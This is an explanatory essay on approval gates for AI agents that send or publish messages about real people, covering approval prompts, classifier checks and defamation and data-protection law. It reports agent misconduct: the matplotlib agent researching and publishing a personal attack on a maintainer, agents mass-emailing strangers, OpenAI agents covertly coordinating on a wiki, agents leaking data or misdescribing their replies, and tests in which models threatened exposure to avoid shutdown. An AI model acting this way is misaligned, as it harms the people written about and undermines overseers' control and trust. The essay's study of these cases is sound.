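# Should AI agents need approval before publishing or sending messages about real people?

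## What the question is and why agents raise it

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a code host (a website where programmers store and discuss software), as well as answer in text. Agents can now send email, post comments and publish web pages without a person reading the text first. They sometimes write about real people, to thank them, complain about them, or pass on claims about their work and past. The question is whether an agent should need approval before it sends or publishes text about a real person, much as many agents already need approval before they delete files or spend money.

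The operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, gives it accounts and instructions, and can stop it. The user is whoever gives it a task, and is often the same person. The subject is the identifiable person a message is about, and is usually neither the operator nor the user. Suppose a shop runs an agent, an employee asks it to answer a complaint, and the answer blames a delivery driver by name. The shop is the operator, the employee is the user and the driver is the subject. The driver can't change the agent's settings and probably doesn't know it exists.

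The question was fairly hypothetical until February 2026, when an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had turned down its code for the charting library matplotlib. *The bot that bit back* (2026), a blog post from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, discusses the incident.

### How an agent sends a message

A chatbot returns text to the person who asked for it. If the text is a letter, that person has to copy it into a mail program and press send, and will usually read at least some of it first. That reading works as a safeguard, though nobody designed it as one. An agent can send the letter itself, so the person may not read any of it before it goes out.

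The model produces only text. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The surrounding software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and a set of arguments. For an email, the arguments would be an address, a subject line and the full body of the message. The software then passes the message to a mail server and returns the result to the model, which writes another request or a final answer. Sending an email is one of Anthropic's examples of something a model can describe but only a tool can do.

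OpenAI draws the same division in its guide to computer use, the technique by which a model operates a browser or desktop. The status "completed" on a request means only that the model has finished writing it, and the developer's application still has to carry it out. So every outgoing message exists as a finished request before the application sends it. A course text from Aalto University describes this more generally as a difference between capability and authority. A model may be capable of suggesting a tool call, but the program around it determines which tools exist, what permissions they have, and whether a person must confirm.

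The form of the request affects how easily a message can be inspected at that moment. A request to an email tool contains both the recipient and the full text. An agent that works through a browser may type a comment in one action and publish it in another, and the software receives the second action only as a click at a pair of screen coordinates. Checking the click alone can't show who the comment is about. Programs written by the model are hard to check for a similar reason. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra operate interfaces by writing code, and in its companion recipes for developers it warns that a single script can perform many actions. In that case, the check has to be built into the functions that the script calls.

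People who think they are just using a chatbot may already be using an agent in this sense. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* (June 2026), a reviewer described asking ChatGPT to write and send a message from the chat window. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reported that by August, Anthropic's Claude could also send, reply to and forward Gmail messages.

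### From draft to sent message

The difference between writing a message and sending it is easy to miss because the words are the same. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts what an agent can do into twelve classes. It rates drafting emails or memos "for a person" as fully reversible and moving funds as irreversible. The phrase "for a person" matters because that person can correct the draft or throw it away. If the agent can also send messages, the same paragraph can reach an employer or a newspaper without anyone checking it first.

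A gate is a check that an action must pass before it runs. A person, a fixed rule or another model can make the check. The obvious place for it is just before the request runs, when the text is complete and nobody outside has seen it. An approval prompt is a gate in which the agent pauses and asks a person to allow or refuse one action. In ChatGPT, the prompt is a card that describes the app and the proposed action, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. The user can decline, allow the action once or, in some cases, allow later actions without further prompts.

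OpenAI also advises developers to have the agent finish whatever safe work it can and ask for approval immediately before the risky step. A user who approves at the start of a task is approving a message that hasn't been written yet. OpenAI also says that neither the model's request to act nor an instruction the agent finds on a web page or in an email counts as user permission. Developers should tell the model when to ask, but those instructions supplement the software's controls and cannot replace them. By that standard, telling an agent to be careful when it writes about people does not amount to an approval requirement.

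Some approval gates give users more time to think than others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three tiers. In the lowest tier, the agent proceeds and the software logs the action. In the middle tier, the user sees a notification and has a short period, for example 30 seconds, to cancel. In the highest tier, the agent waits until the user approves, rejects or changes the action. A 30-second period gives some protection to a user who is watching the screen, but very little to one who left the agent running overnight.

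A system can also combine rules with human judgement. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which the software first blocks any action covered by a "deny" rule, then permits any action covered by an "allow" rule, and sends only the rest to a person. This addresses the problem that people who get too many prompts click "approve" by reflex, while too few prompts can let the agent do irreversible damage.

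### The argument for a gate

The case for putting messages about identifiable people behind a gate rests on five premises.

1. Sending a message about someone acts on a person outside the agent's relation with its user. The user chose the agent and can switch it off. The subject did neither, and may learn of the message late or never.

2. The effect cannot be fully undone. An action is reversible, in the sense that matters here, if the one who acted can restore the earlier state before any outsider has seen or used the change. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, put intended delivery to outsiders in their least reversible class, even where the sender can delete the message afterwards.

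3. The effect can be serious. A claim about a person can cost that person a job or draw a crowd of hostile strangers. How often this happens, and how badly, is a matter of evidence.

4. Without review, nobody competent and accountable has judged the text. "Competent" and "accountable" are separate requirements. A second model might be good at spotting a dubious accusation but cannot answer for it in court. A user can answer for it, but may have no idea whether the accusation is true.

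5. A gate prevents enough harm to justify its cost. The cost includes delay, the attention of whoever does the checking, and the messages that never go out although they were accurate and useful.

The first four premises concern the message, and together they would support treating it as a high-stakes action. They aren't enough to justify requiring approval, because an approval prompt would still be the wrong remedy if reviewers approve nearly everything they see or cannot tell false claims from true ones. The fifth premise concerns what approval gates achieve in practice, which depends on how people, rules and models perform as checkers.

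The premises also may not hold for every message. Most of what an office sends in a day is about real people, and a birthday greeting probably doesn't need the same treatment as an accusation of theft.

### Five test messages

Five invented messages mark out the range.

- (a) An agent writes an email accusing a contractor of fraud and saves it as a draft. The accusation is grave, but the agent has not sent it to anyone.

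- (b) An agent sends a colleague a short email of thanks. The colleague is identifiable and the message has left the agent's control, so a rule covering every message about a real person would stop it.

- (c) An agent posts a public comment during code review, the process in which programmers examine a proposed change, and calls a named maintainer prejudiced. (A maintainer decides which changes go into a shared software project.) Anyone can read the comment, copy it or pass it on.

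- (d) An agent emails one employer and alleges that a job applicant invented a degree. There is a single reader, but that reader is about to decide whether to hire the applicant. The allegation may also be true, in which case the employer has good reason to want it.

- (e) An agent publishes an accurate post listing how a local councillor voted. The post may cost the councillor votes. It is also the sort of information that voters are entitled to have.

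How serious a claim is does not depend on how many people read it. The degree email has one reader but could do more damage than a public post with thousands. The councillor may suffer from a post that is entirely correct, so damage does not always mean that someone did wrong. An approval rule based only on the tool in use would treat (b) and (d) alike because both are emails.

### Who holds which position

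The first position is that an agent should always ask before it sends anything. OpenAI's guidance for developers comes close to this. It lists "sending, posting, submitting, or otherwise representing the user to a third party" among the actions that need confirmation at the time of acting, but lets an agent upload a file or log in to a site with permission the user gave at the outset. Under this rule, the agent in the test could save the contractor draft without asking but would need approval for the other four messages, including the thank-you note. The Gmail reviewer at Tom's Guide also favours asking every time, mainly because a model's mistake in an unread email could have severe consequences.

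OpenAI made a looser promise when it launched an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* told users that ChatGPT would request permission before "actions of consequence". AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a public catalogue of agents, gives checking out a shopping cart as an example of a step that needed the user, and mentions a "watch mode" in which the user had to supervise sensitive tasks. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page directs users to its replacement, ChatGPT Work.

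Others would require approval only for some messages. One ChatGPT permission setting that OpenAI describes approves low-risk actions automatically and may ask about or refuse riskier ones. OpenAI lists sending an email, message, comment or invitation among the actions that may need additional review. *Safety and approvals*, from the French AI company Mistral, groups tools that send or post with those that create, update or delete data. Mistral considers these higher risk than tools that only read, and users can set approval for each function. Google's *Require approval for flows* explains how an administrator can make users approve automated steps that share data outside the organisation. That rule would require approval for the email about the applicant's degree if it went to another company, but not for the note to a colleague.

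Anthropic increasingly lets a second model decide whether an agent's action can go ahead. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier reviews each action in place of the user and aims to block any that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. For email, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* states that messages can go out in this mode without a prompt unless the check flags them or the user's organisation requires approval, and that the check "can miss risky actions". The degree email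 would be hard for any such classifier to judge, because its wording doesn't show whether the applicant has the degree.

The remaining position leaves the matter to the operator and the law. Products already let operators make this choice in their settings. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a "Skip all approvals" mode, in which Claude does not pause and nothing checks its actions automatically, and recommends it only to users who completely trust everything involved in the task. Even for its automatic mode, Anthropic advises users to stay close when the work includes "messages sent as you". The law deals with what happens after a message is sent. HIIG's post distinguishes accountability for a particular statement from accountability for building or running a system that can produce such statements, and suggests that the second may fit better where no human chose the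 words. The post does not discuss whether a person should have to approve the words first. Someone could accept its view of liability and still want approval to be required, or could argue that an operator who expects to pay for the damage will decide sensibly when to require it.

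## What has happened when agents wrote to or about real people

The best-documented case is the matplotlib incident of February 2026, in which the operator left almost every decision to the agent. The person the agent wrote about published what he could find out, the agent logged its steps on a blog, and the operator eventually gave an account.

### A rejected code change

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, which people download about 130 million times a month. On 10 February an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun sent the project a small change. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, a saved copy of the request, shows that the change swapped one way of stacking columns of numbers for a faster one, with speed gains of 24% or 36% depending on the case. The agent took those figures from the project's description of the problem, which Shambaugh had written. Writing it and running the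 timings took him longer than making the change would have, but he had left the task open so a newcomer could learn on it.

He closed the request because the task was meant for human contributors. The project also requires a person who understands the code to stand behind any new contribution. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone.

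The agent then researched Shambaugh. *Two Hours of War* (2026), Longterm Wiki's saved copy of the agent's second blog post about the dispute, describes how. The agent looked up his profile and past contributions on GitHub, which hosts the project. It found at least seven of his performance improvements that the project had accepted, and compared one, a 25% gain, with its own rejected 36% gain. It wrote and published a post about him on its website, then linked to it in a comment on the closed request. By the agent's account, the public fight came about two hours after it submitted the code.

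The post was about 1,100 words long and had Shambaugh's full name in the title. It accused him of prejudice and attributed his decision to insecurity. It correctly said that he had closed the request because an AI sent it and that he had done similar work himself. But Shambaugh (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent ignored the context, presented invented details as fact and searched the wider internet for personal information to use against him. A reader who checked only the accurate parts might have trusted the rest.

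The agent published the accusation with the same GitHub command-line tool it used to submit code, write comments and update its blog, so the post was technically much like the routine uploads it made all day. An approval rule that let the agent upload files to its own website without asking would have let this post through as well.

The agent later apologised, in the discussion thread and in a separate post, but left the original online. Shambaugh worked out from public activity data that the account had been active for 59 hours without a real break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack 8 hours into that period and apologised before it ended. It then kept sending code to other projects.

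About a quarter of the online comments he saw about the attack sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to Shambaugh's own account of what happened or the full thread. That fraction is his impression of the threads he happened to read, so it is weak evidence.

### What the operator did and did not do

The operator came forward anonymously some days later and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to the operator's account, which Shambaugh reproduces, the agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own machine. The operator gave the agent separate accounts and an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's data. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent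 was doing.

The operator told the agent to schedule its own reminders to find projects, submit code and answer comments. The operator also told it to blog often instead of sending messages. Reading the blog was a form of supervision, but the operator would learn about the agent's work only after the posts were public.

Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack and says they didn't read the post before it appeared. One line of the account reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials and is probably missing a "not". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator's only correction was "you should act more professional".

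The agent was already bringing some matters to its operator, who had told it to stop doing so. It's hard to be confident that this operator would have read an approval prompt carefully. The operator apologised conditionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the sentence "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why they kept the agent running for six days after the post. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and the account has since been inactive.

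The operator also released the agent's personality file, a plain-English document called SOUL.md that OpenClaw agents load as part of their instructions. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and encouraged it to hold strong opinions, call out problems, push back against intimidation, and champion free speech.

Nothing in the file mentioned attacking people or looking into critics, and it contained no jailbreak, the kind of contorted prompt that people use to get round a model's safety training. It included some restraints. The agent was to prefer charm to cruelty, and the "only real rule" was not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. Everything else was "fair game", and the file had no line about asking before publishing. The agent published the attack despite the instruction to behave decently, which supports OpenAI's advice that instructions to a model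 can't replace controls in the software around it.

### Who was behind the post

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction, review or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

For the first, he points out that the research and two posts of about a thousand words each came faster than a person could have produced them, and that the prose read like machine writing. The operator's own statement, by contrast, had spelling mistakes, wandered, and used curly apostrophes where the agent's posts used straight ones. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll. The attack stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was monitoring the site. There was also little reason to expect that the post would go viral.

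Within that 75%, Shambaugh leaves open how the personality file became so combative. The operator may have written it that way, since some lines contain very human errors ("Your a scientific programming God!"). Or the agent may have rewritten it over time. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator couldn't say when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two.

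The argument that the operator directed the agent relies mostly on things nobody can check. The operator is anonymous and could have made up the account, including the file. The only activity logs come from GitHub, so they don't include private messages to the agent. The operator could have sent instructions at any point in the 59 hours, and might have enjoyed the attention an agent gets when it seems to act independently. The operator also waited six days to come forward. A cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared within an hour or two of the story spreading, though Shambaugh thinks outsiders were probably behind it.

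The 5% figure reflects both how new such an attack was and a Tsinghua University study, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents.

These are the judgements of one person, who was the target. The 59 hours are strong evidence against a human typing everything. They are much weaker evidence for choosing between the other two explanations, because a single short message from the operator would have been enough to direct the agent. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* said that nobody could tell from the public information whether the agent had acted alone. The operator's statement makes it more likely that the agent did, but doesn't prove it.

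A laboratory study from the same month gives a little outside evidence. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents and were surprised by how rarely the agents acted on their own. Even agents told to be autonomous tended to ask for instructions, and they seldom scheduled their own tasks unless the owner directed them to. The matplotlib operator says they told the agent to schedule everything and not to ask, so the study's findings may not count against an independent attack.

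Shambaugh argues that the degree of autonomy hardly matters, because attacks that take little effort and can't be traced are possible either way. That seems right for the person attacked, but the degree of autonomy matters a good deal for an approval rule. If the agent acted alone, an approval prompt would at least have shown the text to a person who had not yet seen it. If the operator wanted the attack, the prompt would have gone to the person who ordered it, and only a check that the operator didn't control could have stopped the post.

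### Praise that nobody asked for

On Christmas Day 2025, two months before the matplotlib post, an AI agent emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for four decades of work. The agent was part of AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage that gives a group of agents their own computers, internet access and a shared goal. The email contained no accusation, but it caused an uproar. Pike responded with a furious public post about the companies and machines behind it.

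The week's goal was to do as many "random acts of kindness" as possible. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's page on that week, the organisers asked the agents to confirm that each recipient appreciated the act. The agents mostly confirmed that they had pressed send. They sent hundreds of emails, and by Christmas they had one clearly warm reply, from someone with a chair-caning business. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that part of the page, and the project warns that it may contain mistakes.)

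The programmer Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's public logs to reconstruct how the agent emailed Pike. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of one of his code changes, which makes GitHub show the author's email. It typed the address in one session, the subject in another and the body in a third. Its log then recorded that it had not yet clicked Send. About a minute later it reported success, after seeing the count in the Sent folder go from 58 to 59. Before it was sent, the finished email was open in an ordinary Gmail window, where a person could have read it.

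It's less clear what that person would have objected to, since the praise was accurate enough and the email made no false or damaging claims. The trouble was that a stranger's AI agent had emailed Pike at all, as part of a mass mailing. A thank-you email to a colleague hardly seems to need approval, but sending the same words to hundreds of people with no connection to the sender raises a different problem.

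Two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained to the agents directly. Van Rossum replied only "Stop." On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and within the hour also barred them from commenting on GitHub or submitting code there. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, thought the emails had wasted little time overall but accepted that the change should have come sooner. There had been a warning that November, when AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* described how the project's Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors, but the damage was limited because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

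Willison objects that the organisers let agents send unsolicited email to real people without human review, and he thinks the errors are irrelevant. He believes that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also points out that taking away the agents' email accounts would not have been enough, because they had unrestricted use of a browser and could have signed up for new ones.

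The new limits also had a small downside. The agents were barred from writing to strangers, so they built a web form where people could ask for help and emailed Binksmith for permission to launch it. They checked for his answer all afternoon but did not receive one.

Other people have since received similar emails. An agent sent six emails within a minute to the blogger behind AI Weirdness. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Schneier (2026) published an email he had received from an agent, though he had no part in its arrangement with its operator. The agent introduced itself as a Claude model with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, and it said its rules forbade it to use its operator's identity.

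### When a human did the publishing

The day after Shambaugh's first post, the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about it containing quotations that a chatbot had produced and that he had never written or spoken. In one, he supposedly warned that published falsehoods can join "a persistent public record". The words were plausible and fairly close to his real views.

No agent published that article. One of its two reporters said he had been ill and rushing, and had mistaken a ChatGPT paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog for a direct quotation. In a fuller version of his statement published by Aftermath, he said that the false lines got into his outline notes and that he didn't check them against the original before using them in his draft. His co-author had trusted him to supply accurate quotations. Shambaugh guesses that the chatbot couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI tools, and made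 up something suitable.

Unlike the matplotlib post, the Ars Technica article went through competent people who were answerable for it before publication. That is the one difference an approval rule would have made to the post. Ars Technica also had a written policy against publishing unlabelled AI material. The fake quotations were published anyway because nobody compared them with the source. Shambaugh spotted them as soon as he read them, as almost any subject would, but the reporters hadn't contacted him.

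Human responsibility made more difference after publication. Ars Technica withdrew the article the same day, and its editor-in-chief published a note that called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards" and apologised to Shambaugh. The reporter took the blame under his own name. The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun did not come forward for several days.

### Blocked from Wikipedia

According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an agent with that account name began writing and editing Wikipedia articles in early March 2026. Volunteers who review new articles recognised machine writing and flagged it on 6 March. The agent acknowledged that it was an AI running on Claude and OpenClaw, and editors blocked it.

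Some days later, an editor used the one page the agent could still edit to ask what its purpose was. The agent gave a long answer that included the full name of the person it said was its operator. Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing who is behind an account, and the editors could not tell whether the name was right. Because the person identified was the operator himself, he would presumably have noticed his own name if he had been asked to approve the message.

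The agent then drafted a complaint against one of the editors over an insult and the editor's use of a "kill switch", a string of characters meant to make Claude-based agents stop responding. The editors took away its access to that page as well. On its own blog, the agent conceded that the block was fair, but it portrayed the editors who had questioned it as hostile and did not mention its complaint. A site that blocks an agent can't control what it publishes elsewhere, a problem matplotlib also faced.

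As in the matplotlib case, volunteers turned an agent away and it then blogged about them. But Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) reports that the agent's operator told 404 Media he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. If he hadn't said so, people would probably have kept describing the post as the agent's own idea, which is a reason to take Shambaugh's 20% seriously.

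On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, which had ignored warnings and disguised where its connection came from. It stopped without any public quarrel, and far fewer people have heard of it than of the first.

### Tests of what agents will do

Shambaugh connected his experience with tests that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which models tried to avoid being shut down by threatening to expose extramarital affairs and by leaking confidential information. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The tests showed that a model could use a damaging message about a person as a means to an end. Because the scenarios were artificial, they can't show how often models do so in ordinary use.

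Shambaugh regards the attack on him as the same threat outside the laboratory. The cases are similar in that the agent, MJ Rathbun, was trying to shame him into accepting its code. But a blackmailer threatens to release information unless the victim gives in, and MJ Rathbun published at once, using mostly public material. An approval requirement would also have to work at a different point for blackmail, catching a private message to the subject before any wider exposure.

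The study by Shapira and colleagues came closer to everyday conditions, with working email accounts and real people. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail. One agent published researchers' names without their consent. One of those researchers then used this to demand ever larger amends, until the agent agreed to leave the server. An agent also refused to give out a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but then forwarded the whole email thread that contained it. In another case, an agent said it would reply "silently via email only" while posting its reply in a public channel.

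A reviewer could have missed the last two failures. Someone who approved "forward this thread" without opening the thread would not have seen the number, and someone who relied on the agent's own description would have thought a public reply was private. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not try to estimate how often they occur. They had also departed from OpenClaw's security recommendations, for instance by letting people other than the owner give the agents instructions.

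### What the companies have disclosed

The largest known episode of unsupervised posting involved OpenAI's own agents. In September 2026, outside researchers reported that the agents had been using a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers as a message board to coordinate with one another. According to SiliconANGLE, they made roughly 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, with about 17,000 posts on that wiki and the rest on other sites. The published details don't indicate that the agents wrote about any named person, so the episode is evidence of how much agents can post before the public hears of it, not of harm to individuals.

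OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026), and its statement did not say when the company had first known. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* adds that Reuters had found the company learned of the problem weeks earlier. OpenAI responded that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such incidents. Two days after its first story, Fortune reported on more affected sites. At Vanderbilt University, the agents' requests had left one user's access key in a log that anyone could read.

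OpenAI is still reviewing what its agents did. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, a spokesperson says the company is prioritizing the most severe effects on third parties and is also examining "spam-like activity", which it ranks lower. Unwanted messages to or about individuals could easily fall into that lower category, because one email doesn't damage a company's servers.

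### Nobody has a count

Nobody knows how often agents send harmful messages about real people, because nobody has published the number of such messages or the total number of messages agents send about people.

The existing catalogues of agent incidents have other purposes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents (21 of those from Anthropic's reports on its models) and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR picked the most interesting of its own cases after a quick review, and it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. The list also excludes cases in which the user is happy for the agent to harm someone else, such as by smearing a neighbour.

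The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, does include the matplotlib case. It reprints Shambaugh's post under a title containing the word "Allegedly", which is sensible given the doubts about the operator. But the database depends on people sending in reports, so it can't show how often such harm happens either. In November 2026, nine months after the matplotlib post, Matias (2026) was still asking on the social network Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, and linked to Shambaugh's case as an example.

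The known cases are also unrepresentative. The agents that wrote to Pike and about Shambaugh identified themselves as AI, and TomWikiAssist admitted it when challenged. Pike, Schneier and Shambaugh each had an audience they could tell about what had happened. An email telling one employer that an applicant had invented a degree would probably never appear in a catalogue of incidents, because the employer might not realise that an agent wrote it and the applicant would see only a rejection.

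## When a message counts as published and a person as identifiable

Defamation is a false statement of fact, published to others, that damages a person's reputation. In defamation law, a statement is published when someone makes it known to at least one person other than its subject, even if it is never printed or posted on the web. The email about the applicant's degree therefore counts as published as soon as the employer reads it.

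Most of the American definitions come from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law on civil wrongs that US courts often follow but don't have to. *Defamation Publication*, a law review comment, quotes its four elements of defamation. Someone must make a false and defamatory statement about another person, communicate it to a third party without a privilege, and be at least negligent. A privilege is a legal protection for certain communications, such as a former employer's honest reference. The fourth element is a particular kind of harm, which the person suing must show unless the statement is of a type that needs no such proof.

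### One reader is enough

*Ostrowe v. Lee*, a New York case from 1931, concerned a letter accusing someone of theft. The sender dictated it to a stenographer, then mailed it to the person it accused. Judge Cardozo wrote that a defamatory letter is published once anyone other than its subject reads it, and the stenographer counted as such a reader.

The same rule applies to email. In *Project44, Inc. v. FourKites, Inc.* (2024), the Illinois Supreme Court considered two emails, sent under false names, that accused a logistics company of fraud. They went to one of the company's executives and two of its outside directors. The company blamed a rival, which argued that writing to a company's leaders is the same as writing to the company itself. The court disagreed because those three people could come to think less of the company. It allowed the case to continue without deciding whether the accusations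 were false. At least one Florida court has taken the rival's view. Defamation Update's *Publication*, a New Zealand legal guide, mentions legal claims over emails copied to a single person.

A message that reaches the wrong person still counts as published, according to vLex's *§ 6.4.4.1 Publication*, a guide to Arizona law. This matters for agents because they sometimes guess addresses, as the AI Village agents did. An agent that means to complain to someone privately but reaches a stranger has published the complaint. The guide adds that a sender can also be liable when other people repeat the statement, if the sender could reasonably have expected them to.

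England and Wales define publication in much the same way, but under the *Defamation Act 2013* a statement is defamatory only if its publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. The Act sets no minimum number of readers. One reader is also enough in Canada, as Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026) explain in *When AI Speaks for Itself*, a law firm's note on agents that post without human review.

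The stenographer's case implies that, on a strict view, showing an agent's draft to someone for approval could itself count as publishing the accusation, because that person is a reader other than the subject. This probably matters little in practice. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), noted that many American courts did not traditionally treat disclosures inside a company as publication. Illinois courts do, but a privilege may then protect the disclosure.

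### Private facts and harassment

Defamation doesn't cover true statements, however hurtful. US law has a separate wrong for exposing someone's private life, which requires "publicity". The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 652* (1977) distinguishes this from the "publication" required for defamation, because publicity needs a much larger audience. The matter must reach the public at large, or so many people that it is almost certain to become public knowledge. Printing it in a newspaper with a tiny circulation is enough, but telling one person or a small group is not. The matter must also be highly offensive to a reasonable person and of no legitimate concern to the public.

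So an agent that emailed an applicant's real medical history to one employer would not commit this wrong, although it might break other laws. The agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues, which forwarded an email thread containing a Social Security number, would not have committed it either if only the person who requested the thread saw it. It is also unclear how far the Constitution allows liability for this wrong. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled out liability for publicising facts already in the public record, but left open whether publicising other true facts can lead to liability.

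Harassment laws vary, but they mainly concern how someone treats the target, so a hundred abusive emails can amount to harassment even if nobody else reads them. Intrusion upon seclusion, a related wrong in American law, covers highly offensive interference with a person's solitude or private affairs. The American Law Institute gives examples such as opening someone's private mail or examining their bank account. The intruder is liable even without publishing anything.

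These differences affect what an approval rule could catch. A rule that covered only messages to third parties would miss a threat that an agent sent only to its victim. A check on outgoing text comes too late if the agent has already broken into someone's account to find material. A single unwanted thank-you email, like the one Rob Pike received, would hardly be offensive enough to count as intrusion. Hundreds of such emails from one operator wouldn't amount to harassment of anyone if each recipient got only one.

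### When readers can tell who it is

A message can be about someone without naming them. In *Robinson v. Guy Gannett Publishing Company* (1969), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine explained that the test is how the recipient reasonably understood the statement. Neither the author's intention nor the plaintiff's own recognition settles the question. If connecting the statement to the plaintiff requires facts outside the text, the plaintiff must show that someone actually made the connection.

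The Digital Media Law Project's *Who Can Sue For Defamation* gives the example of a claim that a local policeman who recently had a car accident had been drinking on duty. Readers in a small town may know only one policeman who fits that description, so the claim could identify him without naming him. A filter that searches an agent's messages for names would miss it.

Readers can also identify the wrong person. According to vLex's *§ 6.4.4.3 "Of and Concerning" the Plaintiff*, a statement can concern the plaintiff under Arizona law even if the recipient reasonably but mistakenly made that connection. An agent researching someone with a common name could easily cause such a mistake. A dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case describes a credit agency that compared only first and last names with a government list mostly of terrorists and drug traffickers. The agency told a car dealership that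 Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, matched an entry for Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971.

The recipient test also covers pseudonymous accounts. When TomWikiAssist blogged about the Wikipedia editors who had questioned it, most readers would have seen only usernames. But anyone who knew the person behind an account could connect the criticism to that person. If no reader knew, the editor might be distressed but would have trouble showing damage to their reputation outside the account.

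A claim about all lawyers doesn't defame any one lawyer, but a claim about a group can defame each member if the group is small enough that readers would reasonably apply it to each of them. In *Cushman v. Day*, an Oregon case from 1979, accusations of misconduct against a group of 13 police officers could defame each officer. Some courts have become more willing to allow suits by members of small groups. *Small-Group Defamation in an Investigative Age* (Mahoney, 2019) cites a 2017 ruling about a false Rolling Stone story that accused members of one university fraternity. Judges in New Mexico can also use a jury instruction, NMOneSource's *13-1005. Concerning the plaintiff*, to tell jurors that a statement may concern the plaintiff even if it applies equally to other people it doesn't name. If a project has only three or four maintainers, an agent that attacked "the people who review this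 project's code" might therefore defame each of them.

Companies have reputations too, as the Illinois case shows. In England and Wales, a business must show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious financial loss. A company isn't a person in the everyday sense, so an approval rule for messages about people could reasonably leave out a complaint about an airline. It's harder to justify leaving out a complaint about a builder who works alone under a company name, since customers will know who it means.

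### Identification in European data protection law

Whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies also depends on identifiability, but the test covers what someone could find out as well as what a reader has understood. *DPO Handbook* (Korff, 2025) reproduces the GDPR's definition of personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, which excludes companies. A person can be identified indirectly, through location data, an online identifier, or facts about their economic, cultural or social identity. To decide whether someone is identifiable, one has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation in control of the data or by anyone else.

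Whether a person is identifiable depends largely on who receives the text. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the EU's board of data protection regulators, discusses *OC v Commission*, a case about a press release. The release was meant for journalists, including investigative journalists with better research skills than most people, so the court had to ask whether they could identify the person. An agent's public blog post is available to the same readers, and to other agents that can search quickly, so leaving out the person's name may do very little to prevent identification.

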